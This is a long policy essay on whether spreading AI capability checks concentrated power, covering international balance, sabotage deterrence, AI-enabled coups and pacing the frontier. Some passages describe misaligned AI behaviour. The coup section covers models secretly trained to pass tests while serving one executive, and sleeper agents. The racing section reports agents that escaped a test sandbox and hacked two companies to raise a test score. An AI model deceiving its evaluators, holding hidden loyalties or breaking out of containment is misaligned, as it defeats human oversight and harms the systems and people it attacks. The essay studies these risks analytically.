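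Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He suggests two ways this could happen. The United States and its allies might extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group might seize power in the leading country and then block trade that a democracy would allow. In the second case, concentrated power within one country could lead to concentrated power among countries, so rivals would have more to fear from a leading country whose own institutions had failed.

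A single company would find it easier to refuse trades that spread its technology, but it would have less time and much less capital. Davidson imagines a company that builds $1 trillion of robots and factories while it has a monopoly on advanced AI. It would need to double that capital nine times in nine months, to $512 trillion, to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. He first estimated that each doubling would take about a year, though he has since found faster growth more plausible.

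### Does invention matter less than adoption?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, doubts that the first country to invent a technology usually gains the most power from it. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he opposes the "leading sectors" theory, in which a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new industries. According to Wellisz's 2024 review, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Ding argues that long-run growth comes from spreading general-purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy, through many sectors. Another review, the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, compares his view of the contest to a marathon and the older view to a sprint.

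On Ding's account, a few months' lead in frontier models would matter much less than how well a country's small manufacturers, hospitals and farms used AI over decades. China's large research output would also matter less. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he rates China's capacity to spread technology well below its reputation. Open Chinese models would strengthen any country that adopted them widely, including the United States.

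The theory is less reassuring about weapons than about slow economic change. A government needs only a few thousand specialists to use AI for cyberattacks or weapons design, and it can start before most businesses have changed how they work. Katzke and Futerman make a similar distinction. If AI spreads through economies as the inventions of the industrial revolution did, a country that is not at the frontier can still keep up militarily. If AI is more like the atomic bomb, being first matters much more.

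Governments can also stop a technology from spreading. In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner calls the book's theory "apolitical". Political decisions are hard to leave out of an account of AI. American export controls restrict who may buy the best chips, and China's draft controls would restrict which model weights may leave the country.

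### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country that fears a rival's lead could try to sabotage the rival's AI project instead of matching it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert interference, then move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on other targets.

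MAIM changes what a balance of power requires, because a country with mediocre AI could restrain the leader if it had good hackers or missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage is realistic because frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily. They propose that states treat it as especially provocative to run a huge fleet of AI systems that design their successors without human help.

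*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that such a threshold is hard to enforce. AI abilities improve together, so training a model to program better will probably make it better at AI research too. The shift from helping researchers to replacing them may be gradual, with no single step that would justify an attack. Developers struggle to predict what their next model can do, and foreign spies would know less. States could threaten sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they may not know when the threat applies.

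MIRI also doubts that sabotage would achieve more than a delay. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one from before the damage. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both still made progress, only more slowly.

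A delay may matter more than this suggests. In the lag example, a follower four months behind would catch up if sabotage delayed the leader by four months and the follower kept working. A commenter who defends MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's article points out that stealing the leader's weights would also narrow the gap, without destroying anything. But sabotage is useful only if it happens before the leader's speed-up has made the gap too large, and the leader would probably retaliate against the follower's data centres.

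Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a Chinese threat to sabotage an American superintelligence project is credible, because the US could retaliate. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore rather risk American dominance later than nuclear war now, especially if they weren't sure the American project would succeed. Most governments still regard training a model as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do.

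They also argue that deterrence can work without precise limits. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, yet no country has used one to take down the American power grid. Even a rival that refused to stop would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, and other countries would take its refusal as a warning. This is a fair answer to the claim that only exact red lines deter, but the comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a blackout within minutes, while an AI project could come close to a recursion without outsiders noticing.

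Protecting AI projects from sabotage could make war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missiles would still threaten them. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They attribute this danger to the race, and think that agreed steps of escalation and mutual inspection would reduce it. Sabotage might therefore stop one country from dominating the others, but it would do so by making war more likely when a lead mattered most.

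### Could the leaders agree to hold back?

Katzke and Futerman think rivals could avoid this danger by not building superintelligence, and that each would have a selfish reason to agree. They model the choice as a trust dilemma in which each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. They give racing alone a low score because the winner might provoke a war, lose control of its own system or lose its democracy.

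With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it thinks the probability p that its rival will do the same is only slightly above one ninth, because 10p is then greater than 2p + (1 − p). But the numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on how much a state expects to gain by winning alone. If that were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

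A cautious government could still decide to race. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that a rival will build one if it holds back, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. It will then build its own. An agreement that cut the rival's chance to 5% would reverse the decision, so being able to verify such an agreement matters a great deal.

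They expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. But MIRI observes that AI abilities improve together, so the two may be hard to tell apart: the same model might write business software and do AI research. Verification is more plausible for things that inspectors can count, such as chips and large data centres. MIRI recommends moving the red line there, though this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

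*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race. Dung is an author of both papers and of *Against racing to AGI*, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent studies would be.

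Two proposals from RAND researchers require less agreement between rivals. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, which would reduce the reward for attacking it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threatening preventive war. Resilience protects a country against a rival's moderate lead, but nobody can know in advance whether it would protect against the sudden leap that advocates of racing expect.

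### What two leaders mean for everyone else

Most countries will not build frontier models, and a balance between the United States and China would not necessarily protect them. The Soviet-American balance left many smaller countries with little choice of side. Middle powers such as South Korea, France, Brazil and India have substantial economies or research but trail far behind the two leaders. How well a balance would protect them depends largely on whether the leaders offer substitutes for each other's technology or different parts of the same system.

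Suppose a country can buy a complete AI service from either the United States or China, and each has a 10% chance of cutting it off in a given year, independently of the other. The country then has a 1% chance of losing both that year. If it instead runs Chinese models on American chips and needs both supplies to keep up to date, it has a 19% chance of losing at least one. Malaysia is close to the second case, because most companies there need an American licence for the best chips and would depend on China for new open models.

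A country can reduce this risk by keeping copies of several open models and writing its software so it can switch between them. It can also rent compute from more than one company and train local engineers to run and adapt models. None of this requires a frontier model. If Ding is right, these steps might bring most of the economic benefit of AI, because a country that uses slightly older AI well would gain more than one that spent the same money on a mediocre model of its own. They would help less against an attacker with the newest AI, and the country might then need help from one of the leading AI countries.

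Several middle powers control technology that the leading AI countries need. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, Taiwan has TSMC's factories, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. If Davidson is right that AI is most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, many other countries have some bargaining power too. They could trade access to these resources for secure supplies of AI. But a country that threatened to withhold a critical machine would encourage others to develop a replacement. The United States has also already persuaded allies to restrict what they sell to China.

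Middle powers are strongest when they act together. On Davidson's figures, the United States would today need its allies' output as well as its own to pass half of the world total, so they could ask for guaranteed access to AI in return for joining a bloc. They would have reason to be careful, because part of the bloc could later outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology could hold such a bloc together. A smaller ally might want a firmer guarantee, such as its own data centres and a copy of the model weights, before it gave up trade with the other side.

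An agreement between the two leaders could also leave other countries out. Wildeford and Delaney note that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power. A treaty that limited advanced AI and required inspections of large chip clusters would probably bind South Korea and France as well, even if they had no part in writing it. It would protect them from war and from a runaway leader, but they would lose the chance to catch up. Middle powers that host foreign data centres have a particular interest in the terms, because a rival that wanted to sabotage an American project might prefer to attack the parts outside the United States.

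## Would it stop a small group from seizing power inside a country?

Even if the United States and China kept each other in check, a president, a general or a company executive could still use AI to take over their own country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) concludes that the risk is much higher if one developer has the only frontier models, but remains serious if several companies have similar ones. The paper is about AI far stronger than the models of 2025, better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking.

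### Why coups have needed supporters

In a military coup, officers use their troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a leader already in office weakens the courts, fills the legislature with allies and removes other limits on their power one at a time. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

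Either kind of ruler depends on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. A military government in Ghana once handed power back because discontent had spread so widely through society.

The number of active supporters can be small, though. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains a military coup as a change in what soldiers expect of each other. Few soldiers want to fight their own army, so most side with whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them and hope nobody contradicts them. According to figures Hadshar cites, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such coups almost never happen in mature democracies, where soldiers expect each other to defend the constitution.

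### How AI could replace them

A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Forethought calls this singular loyalty, where a system is loyal to whoever its developers trained it to obey. The people buying the systems need not want a coup. In one scenario, an army facing a foreign rival hurriedly replaces troops with robots that must obey both the law and the head of state. The buyers never specify which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

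The loyalty could also be secret. Suppose a chief executive has replaced most of his company's researchers with AI that follows his instructions. He has it train the next model to behave normally in tests but serve him when it matters. That model trains its successor the same way, and a later model helps design the army's weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Hadshar described the examples that existed in 2025 as very basic and easy to detect.

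A small group with exclusive access to the strongest models could gain an advantage even without loyal machines in the army, because it would have better political advice, hacking and weapons research than its opponents. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers, and an AI system can work nearly five times as many hours a year as an American employee. About 4 million copies of a model as able as a human researcher would therefore supply as many hours as all of them. Forethought thinks that a developer could probably run millions or even billions of such copies by 2030, though the wide range shows how uncertain the estimate is.

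These mechanisms reinforce each other. A president with exclusive access to an AI could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. Models secretly loyal to a company's chief executive could give everyone else slightly worse help.

Forethought describes four ways to gain military force with AI, and proposes safeguards against each.

| Route | Must the army already use AI weapons? | Main safeguard proposed |
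|---|---|---|
| Giving orders to openly loyal weapons | Yes | Spread command over several officers, or require several to approve an order |
| Activating weapons with a secret loyalty | Yes | Develop the weapons with AI from several independent developers |
| Hacking the army's weapons | Yes | Use the best hacking models to find and fix weaknesses first |
| Building a new force in secret | No | Oversee weapons research, and any factory that could switch to making weapons |

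### Fewer developers, and fewer people in charge of each

Exclusive access can arise in two stages. First, rising costs may drive some developers out, the government may merge the rest, or the first company to automate AI research may pull ahead. Then a few executives or officials within the leading company or government project may keep the best models to themselves. They could have a legitimate reason, since a model that can design weapons shouldn't be open to every employee.

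Five American developers have fairly even shares of compute, as Epoch AI's estimates showed, but that doesn't tell us how many people control each developer. If three people made the decisions at each company, fifteen people would be in charge. Thousands of employees now limit what a company's leaders can do, because the employees would notice a plot and talk about it. Once AI does most of the research, a company might have few employees left to notice one.

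Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its weapons to overthrow its own government. He said this was because the weapons need soldiers, who are committed to the law, and because several manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers, and a single dominant AI developer would not need to conspire with competitors.

### What a strong foreign rival changes

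A foreign rival's AI does not prevent singular loyalty. If the US army's robots obey the president, they will still obey the president when China has equally good robots. The same is true of China's robots and its leader. Opponents can't install a foreign model on the robots, because the government controls the hardware.

A strong open-weight model from abroad might help auditors a little in detecting secret loyalties, because an auditor whose own AI is much weaker than the model under inspection may miss what the developer has hidden. But Forethought says auditors also need the developer's training data, the model's internals and ideally the training code, and Chinese competition doesn't force an American company to provide them.

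Having leading AI developers in several countries helps most when a small group tries to keep the best AI for itself. Journalists, judges and opposition parties could download a foreign model even if their own government reserved the best domestic one for itself. A model six months behind would probably still give good legal and political advice, though it might be of little use against the newest hacking tools.

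Access to a model is also less useful without the chips to run many copies of it. The university in the earlier example needed 16 chips to run Kimi K3. A developer with a million comparable chips could run it on about 60,000 times as much hardware. Its opponents would get equally good advice from the model but would not have enough chips to check every contract, write to every voter or search every network.

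Distribution can also help someone seize power. Filan suggested that American companies could refuse to sell AI to countries at high risk of a coup. Davidson replied that this would only delay the problem, because China would eventually develop powerful AI and sell it to autocracies. Open weights make refusal even harder, since a government that has downloaded a model can retrain it to remove the developer's restrictions.

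A strong rival country can also weaken domestic checks. Armies that fear falling behind have a reason to deploy AI weapons before anyone has settled whom the weapons should obey. Governments have a reason to merge their country's developers into one secret project, as in Hadshar's Apex AI scenario. Such a project would leave no outside experts able to inspect its models, no competitors selling similar models to others, and no other suppliers for the army to turn to.

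One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post announcing the Forethought study, feared that leaders would respond to the danger of a coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies or by speeding up the race with China. A reply pointed out that only one small group can win a contest for power, so almost everyone would do better to cooperate against all coups. But a leader who already controls the army has less reason to cooperate.

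A close foreign rival therefore probably reduces the risk from exclusive access and increases the risk from singular loyalty. The second effect may well be larger in a military crisis, when a government can most easily dismiss objections as a threat to national security.

### Several suppliers and shared access

Competition between AI developers inside a country does more to prevent a small group from seizing power there than competition from abroad. Davidson thinks two independent developers would provide much of the benefit, because each could inspect the other's models for secret loyalties. An army could also have one company's AI control a robot and give the other company's AI the power to shut it down.

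Using several AI suppliers is a good defence against a coup by a company but a weak one against a coup by the executive. Suppose there are two suppliers, and each has a 5% chance of having built a secret loyalty into its systems. If the risks are independent, the chance that both did so is 0.25%. But if a president can order both companies to make their systems obey the president, the second supplier adds no protection.

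The suppliers must also be independent at every stage. Ten arms companies offer little safety if they all design their weapons with the same developer's AI. Even ten separate designs might not be enough, because Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with 10% of the weapons if the other 90% did nothing. The behavior of the remaining weapons in a crisis therefore matters as much as the number of companies that made them.

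Deciding in advance which orders military AI should follow is hard. Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law, and more tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. It also proposes an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. But people disagree about what the law requires during a constitutional crisis. A committee that the weapons always obeyed could stage the coup itself, and weapons that always followed the letter of the law would also enforce bad laws. Filan pointed out that American independence was illegal. Davidson conceded that automating an army would settle in advance which side it takes in a constitutional crisis, whereas today soldiers decide at the time.

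Forethought's advice on shared access depends on the ability in question:

- **Political strategy** should be available to the public where possible, and otherwise to all major parties, auditors and foreign governments.
- **Hacking ability** should go first to people who protect critical systems, with several parties watching how they use it.
- **AI research ability** should be available to several teams and to outside auditors, so that no one can create a secret loyalty that others can't detect.
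- **Weapons research** should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee it.

Some checks on one possible plotter strengthen another. In an interview with the podcast host Qureshi, Hadshar gave the example of audits that stop companies from adding secret loyalties. These audits would also stop a well-meaning company from adding a hidden way to disable its AI if a government abused it. Similarly, closer government oversight makes a company coup harder but gives officials more influence over the technology. Hadshar saw no robust answer to whether people should trust companies or governments more.

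Davidson prefers several competing developers, with regulation that requires them to be open about their models and use of compute. He thinks existing controls are so weak that even a single national project could reduce the risk if its designers planned for it from the start. A project set up in haste to beat a rival is unlikely to be planned that way.

### The United States and China

Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps, such as an executive deciding to do something outrageous and the plan then working, and gave each a chance of about 40%, or 16% for both. He added that counting the presidential and company routes separately might raise the total. His estimate is useful only as a sign that he takes the danger seriously.

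He gave no figure for China or Russia but considers both at very large risk of an executive coup, because their leaders have already removed many of the usual limits on their power. In such countries, AI might complete a concentration of power that began long before.

The Communist Party commands China's army directly and controls the legislature and the courts. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate Party organisations and to assist the state's intelligence work. China has more competing AI developers than the United States, but none of them could easily refuse an order from the leadership. Training AI to follow the law would offer less protection in China, because the people it is meant to restrain can change the law. China's leaders still depend on officers, censors and local officials to carry out their decisions, but loyal AI could remove that limit on their power.

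A coup by a company is less likely in China, where the state can stop a founder from leaving the country and has a presence inside large firms. American executives have more freedom. They control the strongest models and much of the compute, and Davidson sees few effective checks on them.

The US president faces stronger opposition than China's leader does, from Congress, courts, state governments and the press. Companies can also write limits into their government contracts. But the executive branch controls exports and sometimes access to models, and it can use the Defense Production Act to make companies put defence orders first. Davidson thinks a handful of developers might be in a weak position if the president demanded models without safeguards.

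The president could also claim that robots should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones do now. Davidson thinks this would violate the intention of the Constitution, which divides control of the army, but he isn't confident that its text rules it out. Such a president could act openly and claim legal authority at every step, unlike a company executive with a secretly loyal model.

Trump and Xi's understanding that humans should take part in military decisions would do little to prevent a coup in either country, because the person giving the orders could be the one staging it. Protection against a coup depends on how many people have to agree and whether they are free to refuse.

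### Could it work, and how soon?

One objection is that a plotter would be afraid of the AI, because a model that can secretly serve its maker while pretending to serve the public might be deceiving its maker too. Davidson replies that a company can train a model to pass outsiders' tests without teaching it to pass the company's own, more sophisticated ones. He expects secret loyalties to become possible before models can deceive their developers unaided, because a whole team of researchers and AI systems would be working to instill those loyalties. But he agreed with Filan that executives who worried about misaligned AI would hesitate to spread it through the army, so their worry would provide some protection.

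He also sees practical obstacles. An army uses hundreds of different systems, and one company would have to make all or many of them controllable without military engineers noticing. If anyone kept a copy of the model, a better test five years later might also expose its secret loyalty. These difficulties make a company coup much harder than an executive one.

The timing is uncertain. Hadshar cites a forecast by users of the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 30% chance of a G20 country fielding a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. One such weapon would be far from an automated army. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum post on Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, describes the model as most relevant to exclusive access and also discusses the hacking of autonomous weapons. A model that is strong at hacking makes seizing power by hacking weapons more feasible,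 but that would still require an army with enough autonomous weapons to hack.

Forethought argues against waiting because safeguards take time to put in place. Once a leader has a clear opportunity to seize power, it may be too late to write rules for the army's AI or give courts and legislators access to strong models. Many plotters might also be opportunists, and moderate safeguards would deter them even if a determined leader could remove those safeguards.

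Another objection, raised on LessWrong, is that preventing a coup may not be a priority even if one is possible. Suppose a human takeover destroyed a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover destroyed all of it. Anyone who thought an AI takeover more than 10% likely would then prefer a human takeover that prevented it. One commenter replied that a plotter has to trust the AI with power, so an attempted coup would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over. The argument also holds only if the coup ends the race to build stronger AI. Another commenter expected reckless competition between countries to continue, and with several strong AI countries it probably would.

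### Power without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated even if nobody broke the law. If AI did nearly all valuable work, strikes would lose their force and governments would no longer need productive taxpayers. In her interview with Qureshi, she also says that money would buy power more directly. A billionaire today has to find, persuade and organise workers, but a future one could pay for more chips and run more copies of a model.

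Qureshi objected that people who had fought for the vote would never give it up, and Hadshar doesn't expect them to. In her illustration, Americans still vote, but small party groups choose the candidates with the help of AI from large technology companies. Voters live on state payments and elect whoever offers the most. Few object, because they are getting richer. A small group of business leaders decides foreign policy and investment, and influences what people read and believe.

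She admits almost everyone would have reason to resist. But events might move too quickly, people might not see what was happening, and the winners could afford to buy off their opponents. Groups that now hold the powerful to account would also need their own AI to keep up, so she wants courts, legislators and investigative journalists to have the best models, not just the executive. She was not very worried about extreme concentration with the AI that existed when she spoke, in December 2025. Her argument depends on AI replacing most human work.

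This form of concentration could happen in many countries at once, because it would result from automation within each country. Global distribution might speed it up, since cheap open models would let companies everywhere replace workers. Countries that import AI could be worse off than those that make it, because they would lose tax from wages while much of the profit from AI would go to foreign companies that they might struggle to tax.

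Rival countries have sometimes helped to end tyrannies. Hadshar points out that other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that had different systems. Having several independent countries would keep that possibility open, which is an advantage over a world with one dominant state. But pressure from rivals works slowly, and only if repression weakens a country. Davidson raises the possibility that a dictator could avoid much of the economic cost of dictatorship by keeping free markets and using loyal AI only for the important decisions. He hasn't examined whether this would work.

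People could also leave a country whose rulers ignored them. The threat of leaving now gives them some influence, because their country would lose their work and another would gain it. If AI could do that work, rulers would lose little when people left, and other countries would have less reason to admit them.

The surviving rulers might also stop competing. Hadshar suggests that AI could one day enforce agreements permanently, though nobody knows whether this is technically possible. Several states, each controlled by a small group, could then divide the world's resources among themselves and promise never to interfere in each other's affairs.

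## Does spreading AI capability create other dangers?

Having many strong AI developers makes it harder for any one of them to dominate, but it may create two other dangers. Developers in a close race may skimp on safety to finish first, and people who want to cause harm can use openly released models. In the autumn of 2026, the first danger led to a public dispute over whether American companies could slow down without losing their lead over China.

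### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the first danger, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

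A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, capabilities usually differ so much that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

The model's prediction is its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by about δ/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it also raises the risk of disaster by δ in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose full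 safety if µ is at least en.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses s = ∆/e, also capped at 1, where ∆ is its lead over the second team.

For example, suppose e is 1, team A has a capability of 1.5, and team B has a capability of 1.2. If A chose a safety level of 0.4, its score would be 1.1, and B could win with a safety level just under 0.1. B would then have almost a 10% chance of success, whereas losing would give it nothing. A therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3, so that B could win only by taking no precautions. A wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

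The table gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities that teams might have, calculated from the formulas with µ = 2.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

### When more teams or more knowledge raise the danger

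When teams know no one's capability, not even their own, or know everyone's, adding teams never lowers the danger and usually raises it. When each team knows only its own capability, the effect depends on µ, which measures how much skill matters. If µ is large, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e = 1 and µ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

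The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. At the highest enmity, it is usually most dangerous when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. At low enmity, the race can be safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the danger is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if they also know each other's.

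American and Chinese developers know a good deal about each other, since anyone can test released models and download the open ones. The formula s = ∆/e therefore fits them best, though imperfectly. It implies that a follower catching up makes the leader less careful, which is a danger of spreading capability. It also implies that halving enmity raises the leader's safety level as much as doubling the lead does, and in the example either change would raise A's level from 0.3 to 0.6. Chip controls that widen the American lead but make China more hostile could therefore leave the race no safer.

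Enmity in this model is partly a fear of concentrated power. A country's enmity, e, is high if it expects the winner to rule over it and low if it expects a share of the benefits. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects.

These results rest on strong assumptions: there is one race with one winner, precautions always slow a team down, teams make no agreements, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The last assumption probably makes the model too optimistic about having many teams, because real developers can each have accidents without winning. The assumption about precautions probably makes it too pessimistic. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months, so a more careful developer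 might lose little time. The model also counts any safe victory as a success, whatever the winner then does with its power, so it cannot be used to compare the dangers of racing with those of concentrated power.

### Misuse of open models

People can also do harm with AI that others built. The maker of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, refuse them, and withdraw the model, but the maker of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded it.

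In June 2026, the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. No government could have done that to copies of Kimi K3. If a model turned out to help terrorists, the ability to withdraw it everywhere would be valuable. But the same ability lets one government cut off hospitals and companies in other countries that have done nothing wrong.

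Makers of closed models can't fully control who uses them either. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign accounts, even though Anthropic refuses Chinese customers. A criminal could presumably buy access the same way, though Anthropic could still block the account if it noticed.

Willison reports that Amodei's concerns about open models include cyberattacks and biological attacks. The evidence on hacking suggests that open models give attackers real abilities, but with a delay. In the British and American government tests, Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack, but far less often than the best American models. Open models trail by about half a year on such tasks. These tests measure what a model can do, not how often criminals use it.

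The same abilities help defenders find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. DeepSeek's low cost in A Security's test suggests that even a small organisation could afford this. Despite his concerns, Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends partly on timing. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same program. A frontier model finds a flaw in it, the supplier issues a fix a month later, and each month after that, half of the hospitals still exposed install it. If an open model with the same ability appears six months after the frontier model, about 31 hospitals are still exposed. If it appears after two months, 500 are. Some delay before open models catch up therefore protects people, provided that defenders use the frontier models first and the fixes reach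 organisations with few technical staff.

Delaying a model's release helps less against biological attacks. A supplier can send out a software fix within days, but a country needs months at best to develop a vaccine and give it to its people. A model that helps with such attacks could therefore be almost as dangerous if released six months late as if released early. A developer can try to remove dangerous abilities from a model before releasing it, as Tencent and Moonshot did when they reduced the hacking ability of their latest models, but nobody can undo the release if that fails.

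### The call to pace the frontier

The incident that most changed opinion in the industry involved a closed developer's own agents. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a hacking test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden itself against new abilities.

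A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, not an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures a day after it appeared (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

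In September, Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI has begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement) and the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly behaved agents could do. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling them, but he now thinks that spending an extra year or two on this problem could greatly reduce the risk.

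His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the plan within two days, but President Trump rejected any slowdown, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

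Some critics objected to who was proposing it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares. If a few leading companies agree on a pace for everyone, they may also keep newcomers out, which would concentrate AI power.

Chinese commentators saw the plan as an attempt to hold China back. The state-run newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University linked it to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese models, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the newspaper as saying the plan would exclude China from global AI governance. China's foreign ministry asked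 for an open and inclusive approach instead of fear-mongering. These reactions come from officials, state media and a few scholars, so they are limited evidence of what Chinese developers think of their own risks.

The complaint has some basis. Amodei asks the United States to slow down while keeping its lead over China as large as possible through chip controls and limits on distillation. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

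### How large a lead is enough?

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise overtake them. Following this advice requires a number, but when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, none had a clear answer. She concluded from American policy that the answer was always "further".

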